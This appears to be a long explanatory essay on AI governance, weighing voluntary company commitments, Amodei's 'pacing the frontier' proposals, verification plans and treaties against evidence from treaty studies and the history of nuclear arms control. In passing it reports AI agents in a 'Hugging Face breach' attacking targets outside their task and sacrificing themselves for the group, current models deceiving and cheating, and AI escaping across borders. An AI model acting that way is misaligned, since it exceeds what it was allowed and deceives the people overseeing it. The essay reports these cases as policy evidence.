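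A related fear is that a government or company could gain control of an international body strong enough to stop a training run anywhere, and use that power against competitors. IFP, which supports preparing for a slowdown, warns policymakers against creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. But its researchers also warn about power inside the companies. If a leading developer automated its research and kept its best models for internal use, the gap between those models and the ones available to the public could grow very large. Anyone who rejects an international regulator because it could be misused needs some other check on such a company.

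### China and national sovereignty

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states a common objection in its title. In the game described earlier, an honest country that limits itself while a rival cheats gets the worst result. The country in the lead also has more to lose. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power, thanks partly to American export controls, and must lead in both developing and deploying AI. An equal cap on both sides could remove much of the benefit of that advantage.

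Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes. It is unclear how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This argument weakens the case for racing to win, but it gives less support to a treaty without inspectors, since a country may reasonably refuse to be the only one that keeps a promise. Most treaty supporters accept that point, which is why their drafts devote so much attention to inspections. If inspectors could reliably catch cheating early, opponents could no longer object that other countries would cheat undetected, though they could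 still object to giving up a lead.

The argument from sovereignty would hold even if inspections were perfect, because governments disagree about what AI is for. China's 2023 rules for chatbots, for example, restrict content related to the "subversion of state power", which would be hard to reconcile with American protections for speech. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, describe similar divisions over the internet. The United States has left most decisions to companies, the EU has regulated to protect rights, and China has kept control with the state. These differences have made elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union increasingly contentious. A global AI regulator could face the same disputes, but its decisions would be binding, and voters who disliked them could not remove the people responsible.

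A treaty can avoid much of this by covering only dangers that every government fears and leaving speech, privacy and employment to national law. Plan A goes further and has no global regulator. If AI systems can escape across borders, supporters of sovereignty would also have to concede that refusing all foreign inspection lets a country keep control of its own laboratories but gives it no say over an accident in another country's.

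### A network instead of a single body

Without a single global body, countries could still cooperate on AI rather than leave everything to companies and national governments. Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect AI to end up under a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping international arrangements with nobody in overall charge. They cite climate change, where the arrangements include treaties, the scientific panel that assesses the evidence, funds for poorer countries, networks of cities and a coalition of financial firms. For AI, such arrangements would build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security.

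Klein and Patrick give three reasons for preferring this arrangement. First, AI raises several problems, and different institutions can work on each. Second, membership can vary, so a UN agency might handle access for poorer countries while a small group with the relevant technology deals with a security matter. Third, governments can start before they have a treaty. Klein and Patrick expect formal conventions to be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so they would begin with nonbinding declarations and norms, some of which could later become binding law. This also leaves room to correct mistakes. China, for example, had already relaxed some of its own AI rules by 2024 for fear of stifling its industry.

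Klein and Patrick acknowledge the drawbacks of having several institutions with no central authority. The institutions can duplicate or contradict one another and leave gaps. A government that dislikes one can turn to another or set up a rival, which is especially likely when the United States and China disagree. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning of how fragmented such a system can become.

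How much gaps in membership matter depends on how the developers outside the network behave. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 2% risk of a catastrophic accident every year. The chance of at least one accident is about 18%. If a network of standards covers nine of them and cuts their risk to 0.2% each, the total falls to just under 4%, even with one developer outside the network. But if that developer takes advantage of the others' caution to race ahead and runs a 10% risk, the total rises to almost 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a loose network could be good at spreading sensible practices and poor at restraining a developer determined to stay out.

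Treaty supporters would add that the network Klein and Patrick described in 2024 has had time to produce results. There are now more panels, summits and declarations, but none of them limits frontier AI. Klein and Patrick might fairly answer that nobody has concluded a treaty that limits it either. But if one reckless developer can endanger everyone, their approach needs binding rules to prevent that, whatever form the rest takes.

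### The employees' letter

Many people who build frontier AI think that binding limits may become necessary but that nobody yet has the means to run them. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the number of signatories a day later, and by early August the letter had more than 1,300 signatures.

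The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and they have no way to slow down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder points out that they want the ability to slow down and are not calling for a pause.

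The request was modest enough that people who disagree about almost everything else could sign it. Mowshowitz collects their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that either would be hard to arrange at short notice. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes stopping and fears a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks having no plan for one would be negligent. Ball thinks an agreement could begin with only the United States and China.

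The signatories were a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that puts them at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Many were senior, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signatories know the technology unusually well, but they would also benefit from a slowdown that applied to their competitors, so their signatures are better evidence of what insiders expect than of which policy would serve the public.

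Altman made similar comments that month, saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Treaty supporters found the letter too timid. Nate Soares of MIRI, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, called it decent by the standards of 2024. He compared AI to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of killing everyone on it was small or very large. He also doubted that extra security and oversight would help against rapidly self-improving machines. If he is right, a brake is useful only if it is applied before that process begins, and the letter does not specify when that would be. Some politicians already want to go further than the letter. In *Gottheimer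 Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, supports the letter and also calls for mandatory national rules.

### Amodei's two essays

Six weeks after signing the letter, Amodei published the first of two essays on how such a slowdown might work. He gave two reasons for wanting one. He thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. He also feared what a more capable swarm of agents would do if it had faults like those seen in the Hugging Face breach, where the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group.

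Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers now have real examples to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

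The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order, and training could continue throughout. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

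In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, the plan became an outline for American legislation with five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Companies must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier of AI.

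According to VandeHei and Allen, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, the government could block training or releases, and federal law would mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Congress had passed nothing by early December, but Stanton thinks that could change once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, even if the White House is unenthusiastic (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

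Amodei differs from the treaty supporters in his conditions concerning China. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. A week later he said he could support a pause if it were a global freeze that included China and that others could verify, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. The MIRI researchers propose something similar, but they would start negotiating it now.

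The third reason is the weakest. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never really argues for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If alignment turned out to need a scientific breakthrough that might take decades, a 90-day wait between models would achieve little. Amodei accepts the implication and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It is less clear what evidence would persuade a company in Anthropic's position, or whether its competitors would stop too.

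Critics also question the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power. By November Amodei was making much the same point about his own industry: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Treaty supporters can apply the same reasoning to countries, since an American law would restrain companies within American reach but every other government could ignore it.

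### Building the means first

IFP has turned the idea of preparing first into 23 recommendations for the United States. Its researchers think the employees' letter gives too little evidence for its claims and leaves "pacing" vague. They would define pacing as a conditional rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The aim is to keep sudden jumps, such as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos, from happening every week or every day.

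Until then, IFP wants measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small. They should target serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the use of existing AI, and avoid penalising cautious companies or countries. IFP also sees a danger in doing nothing. After an accident, a frightened public might demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, that would slow safety research and useful applications.

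Much of the programme concerns verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies on testing, would receive at least $84 million a year and lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would build prototypes, provide hardware for others to test them on, run prize competitions and arrange for one fully verifiable data centre to be built. Separate government programmes would pay for research, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation.

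IFP also proposes that the United States and China use their existing dialogue to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare the measures each would need to check on the other. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. These preparations would give governments the option to make a binding agreement later, with tested equipment and officials who already knew one another, but would not oblige anyone to slow down.

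At the same time, IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which it argues gives the United States more time and leverage. But a longer lead could also convince China that the talks are a way of keeping it behind. The plan depends on the controls increasing pressure on Beijing without destroying its interest in a deal, and the recommendations cannot guarantee that.

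Treaty supporters can support all of the technical work and still disagree that it should come before negotiations. If verification takes three years to develop and a treaty takes three years to negotiate, doing both at once would take about three years instead of six. Negotiators would also learn which checks the other side might accept, so engineers would be less likely to perfect a method that no government would allow into its data centres. Those who would prepare first reply that early talks could fail for lack of credible inspections and make the next attempt harder.

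Supporters of preparing first assume that governments will recognise the threshold when it comes and still have time to act. If capabilities jumped within weeks, a government could have excellent inspection equipment but no agreement allowing anyone to use it. Supporters would then have to concede that at least some limits should have been binding beforehand, perhaps through a treaty that took effect automatically when a threshold was crossed.

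### The factual questions

People in this dispute also differ over values, such as how much risk justifies how much delay. But several of their disagreements are about facts:

- **Danger and delay.** How likely is advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, and would a few extra years of work reduce that chance much?
- **Promises and national laws.** Do companies and governments keep to limits when a competitor pulls ahead, and do treaties change that?
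- **The nuclear record.** Why did control of nuclear weapons take so long, and would an earlier start have made it quicker?
- **The nuclear comparison.** Is AI, which people can copy and improve as software, similar enough to nuclear technology for the same methods to work?
- **Detection.** Could inspectors find a hidden data centre, or notice a discovery that made large data centres unnecessary?
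- **Enforcement.** Could anything, from sanctions to sabotage, stop a violator before it gained a decisive advantage?
- **Consent.** Would the United States and China accept limits, and what would each want in return?
- **Time.** How many years remain before limits would come too late, and how many would it take to put them in place?

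## Whether voluntary commitments hold, and whether treaties do better

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments.

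The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks.

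These scores measure published evidence, and actual behaviour may have been better. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But the scores could also make the commitments look more effective than they were. Companies got credit for things they might have done anyway, and several earned points for watermarking audio and images because their models produced neither. Nobody was assigned to monitor the commitments, and many were worded too vaguely to establish what would count as keeping them.

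Supporters of voluntary rules can fairly point out that frontier companies did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other companies, some of which hardly develop models, averaged 41%.

A second set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including many that had made the earlier promises, agreed to publish safety frameworks setting thresholds above which they would treat risks as intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

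The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not delivered every part of the promise. The test was strict, since one missing part counted as failure. The promise did lead many companies to publish something. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from Meta and xAI, as well as Microsoft, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, among others. But Mistral still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, more than two years after Seoul, and the commitments provided no penalty for that.

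The promises that companies kept for a while and then withdrew are more worrying. For the Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises, because the panel marked companies against its own standards of good practice. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

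The index's more useful finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if their models approached a danger line, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced firm commitments with "recommendations for industry-wide safety" that the company does not promise to follow alone. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

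The companies that scored well on the 2023 commitments later backed out of the promise that would have hurt them most. The game described earlier predicts this, because a company is most likely to regret a pledge to stop alone.

Companies do sometimes pause training when no law requires it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and then Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents, Anthropic for several weeks. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume, and outsiders can learn little from either pause about what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

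### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 fixes some of the faults in the 2023 commitments. The administration offered it in place of regulation, and at the launch the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord began with four commitments and no dates, but on 3 December the government's AI task force agreed dates with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but have not signed the accord.

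Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each must also have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment to board review is weaker, because each company "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

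In January anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". The quality of the audit will be harder to check. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the minimum standards are internal. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law sets accounting standards and can punish a company for false accounts. The accord has no such legal backing. None of its deadlines has passed, so it is not yet evidence for either side.

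### What Anthropic did alone

In November 2026 Anthropic went further than the accord asks. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other safety work. Anthropic then began the 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, which *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also describes.

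Amodei argues that one company's restraint can influence others, a theory he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it and tell the employers they turned down, who then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, but the theory has some other support. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The pause pledges are a counterexample, because other leading companies adopted versions of them but all four companies, including Anthropic, then retreated.

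Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay in the November measures postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, though it would still be a small fraction of the six weeks. The main reason is that research and development continue during the delay. The postponed run can then use six more weeks of improvements in method, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

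Waiting before using each new model to help build the next works better, because it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed legislation, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The AI Futures Project also has a stake in the result, since it wants a much longer international slowdown. Even so, it would be surprising if better modelling raised an estimated delay of two or three days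 to a year.

Such a small estimate is a problem for supporters of unilateral restraint. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, Anthropic has probably given up little of its research lead, whatever it loses in sales. The restraint a company can sustain alone tends to change little. A company could do more by stopping its research completely, but as with a pause by one country, the gain would last only until the next competitor caught up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

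Anthropic did aim to delay capabilities, but Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. If more than 100 additional people can make the weights much harder to steal in six weeks, the delay may have been worthwhile even if it changed no forecast.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI company has really paused pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked how anyone would know whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. That is plausible, and the outside evaluators might notice too, but the employee would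 have to take a personal risk, and the evaluators can check only as long as Anthropic allows it.

### The record of treaties

Treaties in general have a worse record than their supporters usually suggest, though they seem the obvious remedy if promises fail because competitors have made no matching promise. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and co-authors reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved in the journal PNAS, and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those in other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, mostly did not.

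The review also found that the treaties that worked tended to do so through socialisation, as governments came to see a rule as normal, more than through slow legal processes. Of the choices negotiators can make in designing a treaty, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve results outside trade and finance. The commentary *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* concludes from this that treaties without enforcement are of doubtful value. Enforcement can be fairly mild. The plan for a similar review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, includes "naming and shaming" alongside legal penalties and fines.

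The 2003 tobacco treaty is binding, has nearly worldwide membership and requires its parties to report on their progress, but it has no penalties. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compares the trend in cigarette consumption before and after countries adopted the treaty, and finds no sign that it sped up the decline. Its legal form still helped some governments. Uruguay, for example, relied on the treaty to defend its tobacco rules before a tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. That article considers the treaty a success and argues that negotiation and ratification give a rule credibility. It also warns that treaty talks are expensive, can fail and bring benefits only much later.

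Governments do no better with voluntary rules. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad, meant to protect countries that are short of them. Researchers interviewed officials and other experts in four wealthy countries eleven months after the code was adopted and again after four years. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*.

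These findings warrant some caution because the review's averages cover treaties that place very different obligations on states. A security treaty may succeed by preventing a rare disaster, which is hard to measure statistically. The comparison between treaties with and without enforcement may also mislead, because governments probably accept penalties most readily where they already intend to comply. Adding the same penalties to an unpopular treaty might lead states to stay out of it.

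### A binding treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest evidence that making a commitment legally binding does not ensure compliance. It took effect in 1975, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* still counts it among the most important binding treaties in its field. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts, but then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it.

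In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention gave it no right to send inspectors. It could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk. AI companies and their governments could raise the same objections to data centre inspections.

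The American record on biological weapons shows that a voluntary commitment can hold. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The United States kept this promise, while the Soviet Union broke a binding one. But Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States gave up little by keeping it. Few people in Washington or Beijing think frontier AI has little military value.

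The convention has still had some effect. Hardly any government now claims a right to possess biological weapons, which fits Hoffman's finding about socialisation. This kind of effect is valuable for making a practice shameful, but less useful if one secret project could do irreversible harm, as treaty supporters fear from superintelligence.

### Legal form, checks and penalties

Separating legal force from outside checks and penalties makes the cases easier to compare.

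| Arrangement | Legal force | Outside checks | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | None built in | None | Public evidence for about half of what companies promised |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | None built in | None | Most signatories missed some part; leading companies later weakened pledges to pause |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Auditors the companies hire | None | Too early to judge |
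| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No inspectors | Only through the Security Council | Large secret violation, with no penalty |
| Trade and finance treaties | Yes | Often strong | Often strong | Consistently had their intended effects |

The evidence most strongly supports penalties. Legally binding agreements without penalties have a poor record, and may be dangerous if they persuade honest countries to relax. The case for checks is more indirect. Penalties depend on checks because violations must be found before they can be punished, but an auditor whose findings have no consequences may change little. This ranking relies heavily on one review and a handful of cases, none of them about AI.

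The claim that only binding rules work is therefore partly right. Promises to hold back have failed when keeping them became expensive, but a treaty would fail in the same way if there were no penalty for breaking it. A voluntary scheme can also acquire penalties without a treaty. For example, if the US government bought AI only from companies with satisfactory audits, the accord would matter much more to the six companies that signed it.

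Trade agreements probably do well partly because their penalties are easy to apply. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization, a country that wins a dispute can get permission to raise tariffs against the country that broke the rules. This process can break down, as it did in 2019, when the organization's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new judges. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, instead restricts its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This gave countries that wanted to keep trading them a reason to join.

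Belfield's chip agreement follows the same logic, so it has better precedents than a prohibition alone would. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may be willing to accept the loss of trade.

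## How long nuclear control took, and why

Some American officials expected the atomic bomb to give the United States dominance, and called it "the winning weapon". The United States was the only country to have it for four years. During that time governments negotiated over a plan for international control and gave up on it. It took until 1963 for Washington and Moscow to sign a treaty that seriously restricted what either could do with the weapon. An earlier start would have removed only some of the reasons for the delay.

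### Warnings before Hiroshima

People in authority had enough warning. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to keep their work on splitting the atom secret, but a French team published its results anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Grace found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

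Before the atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling it. He suggested this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum of 3 July, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces in part, he warned that without a timely agreement any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". The memorandum gave no details of how control would work. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but in September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea, insisted on "the utmost secrecy" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

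That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 seven scientists working on the bomb in Chicago reached almost the same figure in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon, and that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. They argued that secrecy would not prevent this, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not prevent it either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and would almost certainly find its own.

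The committee proposed two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make a bomb, but then no country could have nuclear power either. Alternatively, the board could let countries produce what they liked and track every pound of uranium, which would require more trust. Either way, "no paper agreement can be sufficient", since no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. The scientists also wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan, because they thought a surprise attack would destroy the confidence that an agreement needed. In July, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's (1945) *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which gave a similar warning about what would follow if "rival powers" had uncontrolled possession of the bomb.

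The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The scientists' forecast was very accurate, but it made little difference. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process poor ore, and American negotiators generally assumed that they had many years.

Governments also wasted most of the thirteen months between Bohr's memorandum and Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study of this period written with AI in mind, describes how little governments planned. Secrecy kept most of the people who might have helped from knowing about the problem, and those who did know were busy ending the war, founding the United Nations and rebuilding Europe.

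### The attempt of 1946

Diplomacy moved quickly once the bomb was public. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up on 24 January 1946 in its first resolution. The commission's twelve members were to propose ways of sharing basic science, keeping atomic energy peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting states that complied from those that did not.

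The United States had a forum but no policy to present there. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to produce one. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led its expert consultants, the most influential of whom was Robert Oppenheimer. In March 1946 the two groups finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It is still the most thorough plan anyone has made for putting a dangerous technology under international ownership.

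The consultants thought inspection would not be enough, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. They proposed taking such plants away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Any country operating such a plant for itself would be in violation, so inspectors would not need to prove a military purpose. Countries could still do safe research and run power stations on fuel that the authority supplied.

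The plan also included safeguards in case it collapsed. The authority would spread its plants around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would get them all. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in phases, and would keep making bombs until the authority existed.

Two parts of the plan were weak. It relied on "denaturing", mixing other isotopes into nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists almost immediately criticized this as impractical, and they were right. The plan was also vague about whether the authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them for the UN, probably because Americans disagreed.

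President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the policy, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, says he accepted most of the report but made one major change by adding penalties. The consultants had left penalties out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape.

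Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch changed more than that. He returned most mining and refining to private companies, and his version of the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would have learned one of its rival's most important secrets before giving anything up, and could then have withdrawn from the plan. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the progress of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

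Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a plan that reversed the order by putting disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have to disarm before finding out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

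Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which was probably the wrong issue to focus on. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and a Security Council vote would hardly matter. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it difficult for him to give way.

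The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, a scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose any checking. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin approved two days later. But the veto would have applied to the inspectors too, and nothing in the cables indicates that either man expected or wanted an agreement.

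At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The commission kept talking until July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, and the UN dissolved it in 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. If so, there was a real chance of agreement for less than a year.

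### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. That makes it hard to say which mattered most, though some explanations are better than others. It is harder still because this is a single case and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

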